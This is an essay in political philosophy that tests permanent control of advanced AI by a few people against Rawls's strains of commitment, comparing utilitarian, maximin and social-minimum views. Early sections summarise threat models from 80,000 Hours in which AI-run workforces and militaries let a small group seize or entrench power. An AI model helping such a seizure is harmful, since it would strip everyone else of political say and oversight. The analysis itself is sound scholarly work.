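# Strains of commitment under permanent concentrated control of advanced AI

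## What are the strains of commitment, and what arrangement is being tested?

Concentrated control of advanced AI is an arrangement in which a few people permanently decide what the most capable AI systems do, and nobody else can remove or overrule them. In its most generous version, everyone else receives a permanent, unconditional high income and keeps ordinary personal freedoms, including the freedom to worship, speak, marry, travel and start companies. But they have no part in deciding what the AI does, cannot contest those decisions in any forum that binds the controllers, and cannot vote the controllers out.

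Political philosophy has a test for whether people could sincerely agree to live like this. John Rawls (1999) argued in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, that people choosing principles for their society must not agree to terms they might later be unable to keep. He called the difficulty of keeping them the strains of commitment, and he used the idea mainly against utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce the greatest total or average well-being. Rawls did not write about AI, so applying his test to the control of AI extends it, and in a few places it fits awkwardly.

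### Why a few people could hold such control

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, gives the examples of soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out policies, and citizens who comply. When enough of them refuse, a seizure of power stalls. If AI systems can do this work instead, people's refusal would no longer stop it. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have required, and to refuse to help with them even when Anthropic asks.

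*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Whoever directs an undertaking of that size has to convince many people that it is good, or at least tolerable. An AI workforce removes that need. The profile describes three routes from there to control by a few people, which could reinforce one another. Someone could use AI to seize an existing institution, for instance through military systems trained to obey one official. A company or country could grow rich enough to bypass existing institutions. And those with the best AI could damage everyone else's ability to see what was happening and organise against it. Once the economy and the armed forces ran on AI, strikes and uprisings would have little effect,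 because people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert.

This might not happen. 80,000 Hours points out that competition could keep comparable AI in many hands, and that most powerful people today stand to lose if a rival small group takes over. It also doubts that such a future would go well for everyone else, though it concedes two points. People could live in better material conditions than today's very richest, if the powerful let them, and rulers who were sure of keeping power forever would lose the rational motive for censorship and torture. The second point makes the generous version coherent. Autocrats repress people partly to survive, and these controllers would survive anyway, so they could exclude people from politics completely and still leave them wide personal freedom. 80,000 Hours finds these considerations plausible but not especially compelling. The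 arrangement being tested is defined so that both hold in full, because nobody needs a philosophical argument to reject a brutal or stingy regime.

How the controllers gained their position doesn't settle whether people could go on affirming the result. Anthropic judges the legitimacy of power by whether the process was fair, whether anyone can hold the powerful to account, and whether they act openly. Concentrated control fails on accountability by definition. It might pass on the other two, since the controllers could have risen by building better products, hidden nothing, and even won a referendum.

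### The original position and what the parties want from it

The test starts from a thought experiment that Rawls calls the original position. In it, the parties, who represent free and equal citizens, meet to agree on principles for their society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and its system of property. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing the class, race, sex, talents, wealth or religion of the people they represent. This prevents them from choosing principles that favor those people over others. The parties do know general facts about psychology, economics and politics.

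The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* compares Rawls's agreement behind the veil of ignorance with John Locke's older social contract. Locke's people know who they are when they make their contract. Most of them, including all the women and every man without enough property, would rationally give up their political rights to gain the benefits of political society, and a small propertied class would rule. People who bargained with the owners of the most capable AI, knowing their own position, might well make a similar deal and give up their political say in exchange for income. Rawls objects that the stronger side in such a bargain can use its threat advantage to extract the terms it likes. The veil prevents this because nobody behind it knows who has the advantage.

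The agreement in the original position is hypothetical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a way of working out what people's existing convictions about fairness commit them to. Critics have objected that a hypothetical agreement binds no one, but the encyclopedia replies on Rawls's behalf that the agreement was never meant to create new obligations. So the test does not depend on anyone actually agreeing to give up their say.

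Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same fully adequate set of basic liberties, which include liberty of conscience, freedom of speech and association, the protections of the rule of law, and the political liberties to vote and hold office. The second requires that positions be open to all under fair equality of opportunity and that economic inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last requirement is called the difference principle. The first principle has priority, so a society may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties, and never to make people richer.

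The parties try to secure primary goods, Rawls's list of what any citizen needs. The list includes income and wealth, basic liberties, opportunities, powers and the social bases of self-respect. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* defines "powers" as the prerogatives that come with offices and positions of responsibility. It defines the social bases of self-respect as features of institutions that let people feel confident that others respect their position in society and that their plans are worth pursuing. In a democracy, equal political rights are prominent among these features. Guaranteed transfers would supply abundant income and wealth but no powers over the AI, and it is much harder to say what they could do for self-respect.

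Concentrated control is clearly unjust by Rawls's two principles. In *Justice as Fairness*, a late restatement of his theory, Rawls (2001) groups the basic liberties by purpose. Liberty of conscience and freedom of association protect a person's capacity to form and pursue a view of what makes a life good. The political liberties and freedom of thought protect the capacity to judge society's basic institutions by principles of justice and to act on that judgment. Concentrated control leaves liberty of conscience and freedom of association intact but removes the political liberties. This objection won't persuade someone who rejects the two principles, as a defender of concentrated control presumably does. The strains of commitment are more useful here because they are among Rawls's reasons for adopting the principles, and they start from what it takes to make any agreement.

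### Promising in good faith

Someone can sensibly stake his savings on a long shot while intending, if it goes badly, to do whatever he can to get the money back. He could not honestly make an agreement with that intention, because an agreement requires him to accept the result. Rawls concludes that people can agree to fewer things than they can rationally choose.

Rawls defines an agreement in good faith as one that a person fully intends to honor and is reasonably convinced she can honor. Someone may sincerely intend to keep a promise and still fail the second condition, because nothing she knows about herself or about people in general suggests that she could keep it. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties can judge this only from general psychology, and they must be reasonably convinced that they could honor the agreement even in the worst position the principles allow. In *A Theory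 of Justice*, Rawls considers people who must accept a loss of freedom throughout their lives so that others can enjoy a greater good. He doubts that anyone could be sure enough of keeping such an agreement to make it in good faith.

The agreement also holds in perpetuity, so nobody may reopen its terms after learning their place in society. According to Rawls, a person for whom things turn out badly cannot plead ignorance or surprise, since the parties knew that it could happen, and cannot complain that the original position treated her representative unfairly. In Rawls's scheme the principles last forever, but under most principles the people in charge still change. Concentrated control would make the rulers permanent as well, which adds a separate burden.

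For Rawls, honoring an agreement means willingly applying its principles as the society's public conception of justice, and affirming what follows from them "in our thought and conduct over a complete life." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with grudgingly accepting the principles and living with them. A woman who draws her transfer every month and breaks no rule, but sees the controllers as something she cannot change, obeys the arrangement without honoring it. To honor it, she would have to be able to tell her daughter, and believe, that it is right for neither of them ever to have a say. According to *Strains of commitment* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, a society whose principles are too demanding may still be stable to some degree, but its stability comes largely from coercion, false consciousness and alienation.

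AI makes this distinction matter more than it did for Rawls. He saw it as an advantage when a conception of justice "generates its own support", and any society that depends on its members' cooperation is weaker if they merely obey. Controllers with an AI workforce could do without that support. Their arrangement might last for centuries with hardly anyone honoring it, so its survival would be no evidence that people could bear the strains.

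The definition also raises a puzzle, because honoring principles includes applying them, and a person with no say has little to apply them to beyond her own opinions and conduct. A defender of the arrangement can correctly answer that many citizens in democracies affirm their constitutions without ever voting or campaigning, but those citizens could take part at any time if they changed their minds.

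### Who is worst off, and what they would have to promise

Rawls usually identifies the least advantaged by income and wealth. He can do so because he assumes a society that already secures equal liberties and fair opportunities for everyone, so people differ mainly in money. Without that assumption, if everyone received a high guaranteed income, this measure would show no one as badly off, even people who had lost every political liberty. Under concentrated control, the worst off are therefore those who permanently lack a say, however high their income.

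This is close to Rawls's own procedure. When he argues for the liberties themselves, the parties look at the worst social positions that a set of principles would permit. To show that such positions can be intolerable, Rawls gives the example of a society that limits the political liberties and religious freedoms of small, weak minorities because a sizable majority gains by it. He says he does not need to appeal to slavery or serfdom.

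Concentrated control differs from that example in two ways, the first making it harder to defend and the second making it easier. First, Rawls's losers are a small minority, while here nearly everyone is in the worst position. The objection critics have often made, that Rawls's parties are too averse to risk because they plan around the worst outcome, therefore has little force here. Second, Rawls's minority gives something up so that others may gain, while the people without a say under concentrated control get a large share of the gains themselves and keep their religion.

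The question is whether a person who may end up in that position could promise, before knowing whether she will be a controller and with reason to believe she would keep her word, to affirm the arrangement for life. A negative answer would mean that nobody could make the promise honestly, and that the parties should prefer any available principles under which everyone could. It would not imply that people would revolt or even be unhappy.

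Rawls's parties choose principles rather than particular regimes, so the arrangement needs a principle behind it, roughly that a few may hold final and irremovable authority over the most capable AI provided that everyone else has ample transfers and personal freedom. The principle must also be public. Rawls requires that citizens know the real basis of their institutions, which rules out noble lies and, with them, some of the likelier versions of the arrangement. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, company executives steer a government council through AI systems that also filter the news and advise the public, until hardly anyone can get an unbiased picture of who holds power. Even people who were content in that world would not have agreed to the arrangement, because they would not know what it was.

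A second adjustment is to let the parties know that machines may be able to replace the cooperation of most people. They need this further general fact because Rawls keeps from them even the range of techniques available to their society, so strictly speaking they could not know that advanced AI exists. Giving them this fact seems harmless, since no party can learn from it who holds which place in society.

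The last difficulty is more basic, because it concerns whether justice applies at all. Following the philosopher David Hume, Rawls holds that questions of justice arise under certain circumstances, which the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists. Resources are moderately scarce, people are roughly similar in their mental and physical faculties, and each is vulnerable to the united force of the others. Advanced AI could relieve the scarcity and end the controllers' vulnerability. Someone who took the list strictly might conclude that justice no longer applies between the controllers and everyone else. That would be a strange result, since the controllers would owe least to the people they had most completely overpowered. Rawls also bases equality on the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, which people keep whether or not anyone still needs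 their labor or fears their anger.

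## How did the argument count against utilitarianism?

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls uses the strains of commitment mainly against the principle of average utility, on which a society should maximize the average well-being of its members. He thinks the parties would prefer this to the older utilitarian aim of maximizing total well-being, because each party cares how one person's life will go, and a society can raise its total by having more people. Average utility is also the principle a defender of concentrated control would most naturally use. If a few people running very capable AI could make the typical person far richer, the average would rise, and a utilitarian would need a strong reason to refuse.

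### The argument in five steps

Rawls doesn't number the premises of this argument, but it has roughly the following form:

1. People can agree to a principle in good faith only if they have reason to believe that they could keep the agreement in the worst position the principle allows.
2. In some realistic circumstances, average utility requires some people to lose freedom, or to accept worse prospects for their whole lives, because others gain more than they lose.
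3. Nobody in the original position can be sure that she could accept such a loss.
4. The parties have an alternative, Rawls's two principles, that exposes nobody to this risk.
5. The parties therefore cannot agree to average utility in good faith.

Utilitarians can dispute that their principle would require such losses, because most people are miserable without freedom and the gains to others will rarely be large enough to compensate. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls lists the premise that utilitarianism would require them among the controversial points in his case. But the argument doesn't depend on how often the losses would happen. Waldron (2015), in *The strains of commitment*, observes that utilitarianism has no basic requirement that burdens be tolerable for the people who carry them. A large enough gain to others can outweigh any burden, so the parties have to ask whether they could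 keep their agreement even then.

The premise about what people could accept has to allow for the enormous sacrifices they often make for one another. Rawls agrees that affection often moves people to make them, and that emergencies may call for them. But the principle of average utility governs the basic design of society, so a person whose prospects are lower for her whole life has to regard other people's greater advantages as a sufficient reason for that. Her sacrifice is not a temporary response to an emergency, and she may feel no particular affection for the people who benefit. Rawls writes that agreements like this "exceed the capacity of human nature." He infers that a utilitarian society would be unstable unless it could cultivate sympathy and benevolence very widely and intensely.

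The argument needs the premise about an alternative because it compares conceptions of justice. If one conception might leave people in positions they could not accept, and another guarantees institutions they could honor wherever they ended up, the parties must choose the one with the guarantee. Doubt about whether people could keep an agreement, and so make it in good faith, is not enough to rule it out, because Rawls allows that the parties would have to set this problem aside if every candidate carried similar risks.

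### Why agreeing is harder than choosing

A gambler may plan to get his money back if he loses, and that plan is part of what makes the gamble sensible. Now suppose that he and everyone else must agree that the result will stand and that it will be just. He would then break his word if he joined the other losers to get the rules changed, so he may be unable to enter the gamble honestly. A person could rationally choose anything she can agree to in good faith, but some gambles are rational only for people who haven't promised to accept the result.

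Some critics have objected that Rawls's parties make no real contract, because behind the veil of ignorance they have nothing to bargain with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that many contracts are mutual pledges rather than trades, such as marriage and the Mayflower Compact, in which a group of settlers bound themselves into a political body. Each party gives her own commitment and receives everyone else's. If she secretly kept a fallback, she would receive their commitment without giving her own.

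Under concentrated control of AI, a loser could not fall back on changing the rules, because the controllers could defeat any attempt to do so. In practice, the gambler and the promisor would be equally unable to escape a bad result, but only the promisor would have promised to affirm it.

### Three arrangements for a thousand people

An example with invented numbers helps illustrate what this argument adds to simpler ways of comparing societies. In the example, a society of 1,000 people has three possible ways of controlling its most capable AI.

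| Arrangement | Incomes | Average income | Lowest income | People with a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | 500 people get 50 and 500 get 70 | 60 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Concentrated control with transfers | 10 people get 1,000 and 990 get 100 | 109 | 100 | 10 |
| Concentrated control without transfers | 10 people get 20,000 and 990 get 10 | 209.9 | 10 | 10 |

These numbers assume that shared control makes everyone poorer, perhaps because voting and oversight slow everything down. This may well be false, but assuming it makes the case for concentrated control stronger.

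Someone who treats income as well-being and maximizes the average has to choose concentrated control without transfers. Ten people with 20,000 each raise the average to 209.9, even though the other 990 have only 10 each. A party who thought she had an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 people would make the same choice, because her expected income would also be 209.9. Someone who looks only at the lowest income will choose concentrated control with transfers, because the lowest income there is 100, rather than 50 or 10.

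Few utilitarians would treat income as well-being, because extra money does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in income adds the same amount of well-being, so that an income of 10 counts as 1, an income of 100 as 2, and an income of 1,000 as 3. The average is then about 1.77 for shared control, 2.01 for concentrated control with transfers, and 1.03 for concentrated control without them. A utilitarian using this measure would reject concentrated control without transfers but choose it with them.

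No method that looks only at incomes and prefers more to less could favor shared control over concentrated control with generous transfers, because the poorest person under the latter has 100 and the richest person under shared control has 70. Only a test that counts the fact that 990 people have no say can favor shared control. The argument from the strains of commitment can do so without assuming that liberty comes before income, because it depends on whether any of the 990 could have promised in good faith to honor the arrangement.

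The argument applies better to concentrated control without transfers than to concentrated control with them. Without transfers, 990 people are poor and powerless so that ten can be extremely rich, which is the kind of sacrifice Rawls had in mind. With transfers, the 990 have lost their say but have more money than they would have had under shared control. If they could not honor that arrangement, the only reason would be that they had lost their say, and Rawls's argument against average utility doesn't show that this loss would be enough.

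### Maximin and aversion to risk

Looking only at the lowest income is one use of the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls also used maximin to guide the parties' choice, and many readers took it to be his whole case against utilitarianism. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked the rule with the example of a New Yorker who has two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that he can take only by flying there. The plane might crash, and death is worse than a dull job, so under maximin he should stay in New York however small the chance of a crash and however much he wants the Chicago job.

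Rawls replied that he had never meant maximin for all decisions, which he agreed would be irrational. He thought it sensible only when the safest option guarantees a quite satisfactory result and the other options could turn out intolerably. He also stipulated that the parties cannot reliably estimate probabilities, though he later gave this a minor role. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* objects to assuming that the parties would care very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Taken literally, this would mean that they wanted primary goods the way a climber wants a pair of nailed boots, with no use for a single boot or a second pair. The objection is fair in the case of the thousand people, since an income of 100 is meaningfully better than 50.

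Waldron calls the maximin argument precarious and reports that most commentators have a low opinion of it, but he holds that the argument from the strains of commitment does not depend on it. I think the example supports this claim.

A party who uses maximin ranks every option by its worst outcome, whereas one who considers the strains of commitment rejects any option she could not honor from its worst position. She doesn't need to estimate probabilities, though the worst position must be a real possibility. Whether she enjoys taking risks doesn't matter either, because enjoying risk would not help her keep a promise that is too hard to keep.

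Rawls doesn't separate the two arguments so cleanly. In *A Theory of Justice* he says that his main arguments fit the pattern of maximin reasoning, and in *Justice as Fairness* he adds good faith as a further consideration after claiming that average utility has intolerable outcomes. But he consistently denied that his case depended on timid parties. Rawls (1974), in *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave*, treated risk aversion as a consequence of his argument rather than an assumption, and discussed the strains of commitment in a separate section. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty were "two very different things."

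Maximin could favor shared control if the parties ranked outcomes by more than income. They would first have to decide whether an income of 100 without a say is worse than an income of 50 with one, which maximin does not settle. They could decide by considering the strains of commitment, because a position that nobody could honestly promise to accept is worse, as a basis for agreement, than a poorer one that people could accept.

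### Harsanyi's objection that utility already counts the misery

Harsanyi had used a version of the original position before Rawls did. He imagined someone who must choose between social systems while having an equal chance of taking the place of each member, including that member's tastes and attitudes. He argued that a rational person in that situation would choose the system with the highest average utility. *What is the general Welfare?*, a 2025 paper on welfare economics, points out that this treats people equally before they know their positions but doesn't guarantee against extreme inequality afterwards.

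 Maximin, as *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) adds, does protect people against extreme deprivation.

A utilitarian like Harsanyi can answer the strains of commitment directly. He takes utility to measure how much importance people attach to things, of which income is only one. If people without a say are miserable or resentful, their utility is lower, and the average already reflects this. If we again treat income as well-being, but subtract an amount from each of the 990 people for lacking a say, concentrated control with transfers has a lower average than shared control once that amount exceeds about 49.5. If the amount is smaller, the utilitarian concludes that the money is worth more than the say, and sees no need for a separate test.

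Harsanyi distrusted any rule that forbids this kind of weighing. He thought there were good reasons to believe that some poor countries could not start growing economically without concentrating much power in their governments, and perhaps curtailing some civil liberties. He did not think this justified the complete suppression of liberties by the dictatorships of his time, but he asked what right a moral philosopher had to tell these poor countries that no amount of development could justify even a slight curtailment. If advanced AI promised to end poverty and most diseases, a defender of concentrated control could ask the same question with even more at stake.

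Rawls anticipated the reply that utility already includes everything, and answered it with his requirement that a society's principles be public. If people lose some self-respect when they know their society follows the principle of utility, utilitarians have to accept that loss. They can't avoid it by teaching everyone to believe in equal rights instead. And if average utility would be highest in a society that publicly followed Rawls's two principles, the parties would choose those principles, and it would be a mistake to call the result utilitarian. This answer is strong against a utilitarian who wants to keep the principle hidden, but weaker against one who would announce it and include the effects of the announcement in the calculation.

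Harsanyi's later work makes the objection harder for him to use. According to Rawls, he came to exclude from utility what he called antisocial preferences, such as malice, envy, resentment and the pleasures of cruelty. If resentment doesn't count, Harsanyi can't answer that the average already includes the resentment of people without a say. Rawls asks what utilitarian reason there could be for the exclusion, and wonders whether it rests on an unstated theory of rights. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, criticizes a similar adjustment, in which Harsanyi set aside choices people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath considers the resulting theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom.

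A more basic problem would remain even if Harsanyi counted resentment in full. Suppose having no say lowers the well-being of each of the 990 people by 30 units. Concentrated control with transfers then has an average of 79.3, still well above 60, so the utilitarian recommends it even after counting all the misery it causes. Each of the 990 people still has to live with her own loss, and the calculation doesn't show that she could honor the arrangement that imposes it. Rawls's complaint is that a burden can be too heavy for the person who carries it even when a correct sum has included it. Harsanyi's objection would succeed against a different complaint, that utilitarians forget about misery.

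A utilitarian could respond by giving people's lack of a say so much weight that no income could make up for it. Rawls accepts that his theory, like any other, can take the form of maximizing a "suitably doctored utility function," but he thinks this is trivial, because the function would only restate his assumptions about what free and equal citizens need. The real disagreement is about whether a rational person would always trade one interest for enough of another. Rawls denies this for religious, philosophical and moral convictions. He concedes that if a utilitarian insists on it, the two sides have reached an impasse.

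### Whether "cannot" means more than "would rather not"

For most of history people have lived under rulers they did not choose, and many sincerely believed those rulers had a right to rule. A skeptic can therefore ask whether Rawls has found something people cannot do or only something they would rather not do. His wording leaves this open, because he writes that the parties must avoid agreements whose consequences they "cannot accept," and in the next sentence that they will avoid those they could keep "only with great difficulty." Scanlon, in *Rawls' Theory of Justice*, describes the parties as looking for principles that are both rational and psychologically possible to adhere to, which are two different requirements.

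Given what Rawls means by good faith, mixed evidence that people could honor such an agreement is already a reason not to promise, so he doesn't have to show that honoring it is impossible. The contented subjects of past kings give the parties little confidence, because many of those subjects thought that God had appointed the king. Rawls sets such traditional orders aside. He is concerned with societies whose members cooperate for their own good as individuals. The less fortunate in those societies can't tell themselves that they are serving a religion or a culture that everyone has a duty to maintain.

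This makes the argument depend on evidence about human psychology, and Rawls offers little of it. *The Roles of Moral Psychology in the Philosophy of John Rawls* (Hetherington 2012) concludes that by Rawls's own criteria the theory needs much more psychological and sociological investigation. Rawls can reply that the parties only need to know which of two conceptions of justice involves more stress, and that general knowledge is enough for this. That is plausible when one conception permits religious persecution, but much less obvious when people must choose between an income of 100 without a say and an income of 50 with one.

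Rawls has another defense that relies less on psychology. He holds that some interests are not negotiable, and that parties who gambled with religious freedom would show that they did not understand what religious belief is. He admits that this remark is not an argument. The defense also doesn't carry over easily to the generous version of concentrated control, where people keep their religious freedom. A defender of that version can say that a vote is nothing like a faith, and that few people build their lives around politics. To use the defense against this version, a critic would have to show that having a say matters to people in a comparable way.

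### The strain on the well off

Harsanyi also turned the complaint against Rawls's difference principle. If the original position had been a real historical event, he argued, anyone except the worst-off person could blame an ancestor who had voted to give the worst off undue priority. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi takes the difference principle to require that the doctor treat the cancer patient, because he is less fortunate, and let the other die. Rawls answered that his principle applies to a society's large institutions, not to a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi found this answer inept, because the example easily extends to a national policy for distributing scarce medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients.

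He also doubted that people could sustain the public spirit that Rawls's society seems to need. He thought whole societies had managed it only for short periods, such as during revolutions and very popular wars. If he is right, Rawls's principles also create serious strains of commitment.

Rawls concedes that any principle may require large sacrifices from some people, but he argues that the sacrifices differ. Under his two principles, the well off give up additional income but keep all their basic liberties, and they still have more than the less fortunate. Under average utility, people who already have less may have to accept even worse prospects and may lose some of their basic liberties. Rawls also observes, in a passage that Otsuka (2025) examines in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, that people in authority are better placed to take more than the difference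 principle allows. When they publicly affirm the principle anyway, they give the less advantaged clear evidence that they accept reciprocity, meaning they want to gain only on terms that also benefit those who gain less.

This answer is reasonable for ordinary rich people. In the example of the thousand people, though, shared control costs everyone money, including the 990 who would otherwise have had 100. Rawls's argument requires the alternative to be satisfactory. If an income of 50 left people hungry, shared control would impose an excessive strain too, and the comparison would no longer clearly favor it.

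### Controllers who could have kept their position

Rawls considers people who benefit from clearly unjust institutions and so have more to lose than most. He grants that they may find it hard to reconcile themselves to the necessary changes, but adds that "they will know that they could not have maintained their position anyway." He doesn't elaborate, and the remark can mean two things.

Rawls's reassurance may be a prediction. Slaveholders and aristocrats depended on other people's labor and obedience, so they had reason to expect that their position would not last. Giving up a position is easier for someone who would have lost it anyway. Controllers with an AI workforce and AI-run armed forces might have no such expectation. The reassurance would be false for them, and they could know that only their own restraint, or an agreement they made before they had the power, kept them from ruling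 for as long as they liked.

The remark may instead concern justification. Rawls describes these institutions as resting on principles that have no claim to acceptance, so perhaps he means that the beneficiaries could never have justified their position to anyone. Advanced AI doesn't change that. On this reading, the controllers couldn't fairly complain about losing power, but giving it up would be no easier for them, and the strains of commitment are about how hard it is to keep an agreement.

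The difficulty matters for shared control because that arrangement would have to last among people who might one day be able to seize the AI for themselves. *Artificial Persons*, a 2026 paper on whether AI systems could count as citizens in Rawls's sense, explains why Rawls wants people to act from a real commitment to justice.

According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), people who comply only for strategic reasons may stop complying if political circumstances change. An executive who supports shared control only because she would lose a fight over it has no reason to keep supporting it once her AI would enable her to win.

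In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls discusses a model by the economists Howe and Roemer that treats an agreement as stable if, once people know their positions, no group can guarantee all its members something better by breaking away. If the ten potential controllers could break away from shared control, take the AI with them, and get 20,000 each, shared control would be unstable in this sense. Concentrated control without transfers might be stable, because the other 990 people would have nothing to break away with. Rawls objects that the payoffs from breaking away have no place in the original position, and he prefers to ask whether anyone in the society is dissatisfied with its principles. By that standard, the dissatisfaction of 990 people with an income of 10 and no say would count heavily against concentrated control, even though they could do nothing about it.

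Rawls's argument therefore doesn't need his remark about the beneficiaries of injustice, but it does need a direct comparison of two strains. The strain on the potential controllers still counts even though there are only ten of them, since a principle fails if even one person could not honor it. Under shared control, they would give up the chance to rule but keep their liberties, a decent income and the same say as everyone else. Under concentrated control, the other 990 people would give up any part in deciding how they are ruled.

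## Would a generous guaranteed income remove the strain?

In the thousand-person example, concentrated control with transfers gives each of the 990 people without a say an income of 100, twice what the poorest would have under shared control. A defender of concentrated control can fairly ask what they would still resent. Many of the positions that maximizing average utility could force on people involve poverty as well as a lack of freedom, and perhaps the poverty is what makes them unbearable.

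### Waldron's case for a floor

Jeremy Waldron made a version of this argument in his 1986 article *John Rawls and the Social Minimum*, where he asked how much economic equality the strains of commitment can justify. Rawls thought they supported the difference principle. Waldron compared that principle with a mixed view that keeps Rawls's equal liberties, guarantees everyone a social minimum (a level of resources below which nobody may fall), and otherwise lets the economy maximize average well-being.

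*John Rawls' Theory of Justice and Mixed Conception with a Social Minimum* (Wu, 2016) illustrates the choice with invented yearly incomes. Under the difference principle, the richest fifth of people earn $160,000 each, the middle three-fifths $50,000 and the poorest fifth $30,000. Under the mixed view, they earn $200,000, $60,000 and $20,000. Average income is higher under the mixed view, at $80,000 rather than $68,000, but the poorest fifth earn a third less.

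Waldron thinks whether they could still honor the arrangement depends on whether they could live decently. If people instead turned against a system over any sacrifice that a different one would have spared them, even a very comfortable person would give up her allegiance on learning that she could have had more, which he finds unrealistic. In an example of Wu's, Waldron's view implies that someone earning $18,000 a year would be less disaffected than someone earning $10,000 in another society, even if the gap between rich and poor were the same in both.

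Wu explains that Waldron regards reckless action as a normal human response to severe deprivation. Waldron concludes that severely deprived people cannot go on supporting the institutions that keep them deprived, so nobody can promise in advance to do so. A floor just above severe deprivation makes the promise possible again, and need is no reason to set it higher. Green (2010), in *Rawls and a social minimum*, adds that Waldron also criticizes Rawls for never explaining why avoiding the strains would take as much as the difference principle provides.

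Waldron (2011), in *Socioeconomic Rights and Theories of Justice*, extends the thought to a society where everyone lives in great luxury. It seems odd for the parties to commit to always prioritizing whoever has the least luxury, even if that leaves less luxury overall. They don't know how prosperous their society is, but they could adopt a conditional principle. The worst off would have a special claim while they were below some absolute level of deprivation, and might lose it once they rose above it.

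The best argument for guaranteed transfers is that people without a say would receive far more than a decent minimum. If need causes the strain, the transfers would be much more than enough to remove it.

Waldron is guessing about what disaffects people, however, and others guess differently. In *What About a Social Minimum?*, the notes from an undergraduate class on his article, two students thought that people judge their position by comparison, so a wide enough gap could disaffect them well above any floor. One of the two also suspected that people mind the gap in wealth less than the control over politics and civil life that it gives the rich. Nobody in the class tested these ideas, but the distinction between wealth and control matters a lot here, because a recipient under concentrated control might live nearly as comfortably as a controller while controlling nothing.

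### Rawls's concession and his reply

Rawls had doubted that a guaranteed minimum was a real alternative to his view, because he suspected that people choosing its level would unknowingly rely on the difference principle. In *Justice as Fairness*, he accepts that Waldron showed he was mistaken, since the needs of a decent life provide a separate standard. He then revises his argument and asks whether a minimum set by that standard would keep the strains of commitment from becoming excessive.

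Rawls describes two reactions to excessive strain. People may become sullen and resentful, see themselves as oppressed, and be ready to protest violently when they get the chance. Or they may withdraw into their own social world, feeling left out and growing cynical. They don't rebel, but they stop regarding society's principles as their own.

Rawls grants that a decent minimum would prevent the violent reaction, but he thinks it "seems inadequate" to prevent withdrawal. To avoid withdrawing, the least advantaged have to see themselves as full members of society and understand how other people's greater advantages benefit them. Someone defending the guaranteed minimum in Wu's example would have to tell the poorest fifth that an extra $40,000 for each of the richest justifies their own loss of $10,000. Accepting this for life would take a lot of sympathy with people who are already better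 off. Rawls thinks a society does better to rely on reciprocity, because people respond in kind to what others do for them much more readily than they identify with others' interests. He concludes that the minimum, whatever it provides beyond essential needs, has to be based on an idea of reciprocity.

Rawls's reply is cautious. He offers no evidence that people on a needs-based minimum withdraw, and he concedes that this minimum might in practice be close to the one the difference principle sets. He also says that the case for the difference principle over the needs-based minimum is less clear and decisive than the case for equal liberties over average utility. His argument concerns people who already view themselves as free and equal citizens. Someone who had never thought of herself that way might live on the minimum without feeling left out.

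A defender of concentrated control can also accept the reply and revise the proposal. If a guaranteed minimum income fails because it isn't tied to the gains of the better off, the controllers could promise everyone else a fixed share of everything the AI produces, so that everyone would grow richer when the controllers did. They could even set the transfer as high as the difference principle would require. If people withdrew only because of a lack of monetary reciprocity, this would prevent their withdrawal.

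### The liberties that both sides assume

Although Waldron and Rawls both discuss what the worst off could bear, they are arguing about money among people who already have equal liberties. Rawls's restated case consists of two comparisons. In the first, he compares his two principles with average utility, and the result depends on the liberties. In the second, both options guarantee equal liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and what Rawls calls the fair value of the political liberties, meaning roughly that wealth should not decide who has political influence. They differ only in how they distribute income and wealth.

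The person on Waldron's floor earns $20,000 a year, but she can vote, stand for office and campaign for a higher floor. Concentrated control would leave her with no such say over the AI. It fails the comparison of liberties, which comes before the comparison of incomes, so Waldron could be completely right against Rawls without helping the defenders of concentrated control. He shows at most that people who have a say can manage with enough money, and it doesn't follow that even a generous income would be enough for people who have no say.

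Rawls distinguishes between a liberty and its worth. As Waldron explains, Rawls holds that poverty lowers the worth of liberty, because poor people can do less with the freedoms they have, but he does not count it as a loss of liberty. Under concentrated control, transfers would raise the worth of many freedoms. A recipient could afford to travel anywhere, publish a magazine, or found a church. But the money could not raise the worth of political liberty over the AI, because she would have no such liberty.

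The debate about the floor still gives some indirect reason for concern. If people who vote and live decently might withdraw, people with the same income and no vote presumably might too. But the guaranteed incomes considered here are much higher than Waldron's minimum. Anyone who claims that a generous income would remove the strain needs to show either that transfers can make people members of a society in which they have no say, or that enough money makes up for not being members.

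### Reciprocity when the recipients contribute nothing

According to Rawls, the least advantaged in a just society are owed reciprocity because they do their full share on terms that everyone recognizes as mutually advantageous. He says they are not "objects of our charity and compassion, much less our pity." Advanced AI could leave them without a share to do. If it builds the houses, grows the food and runs the hospitals, people receiving a guaranteed income would contribute nothing that the AI's controllers need.

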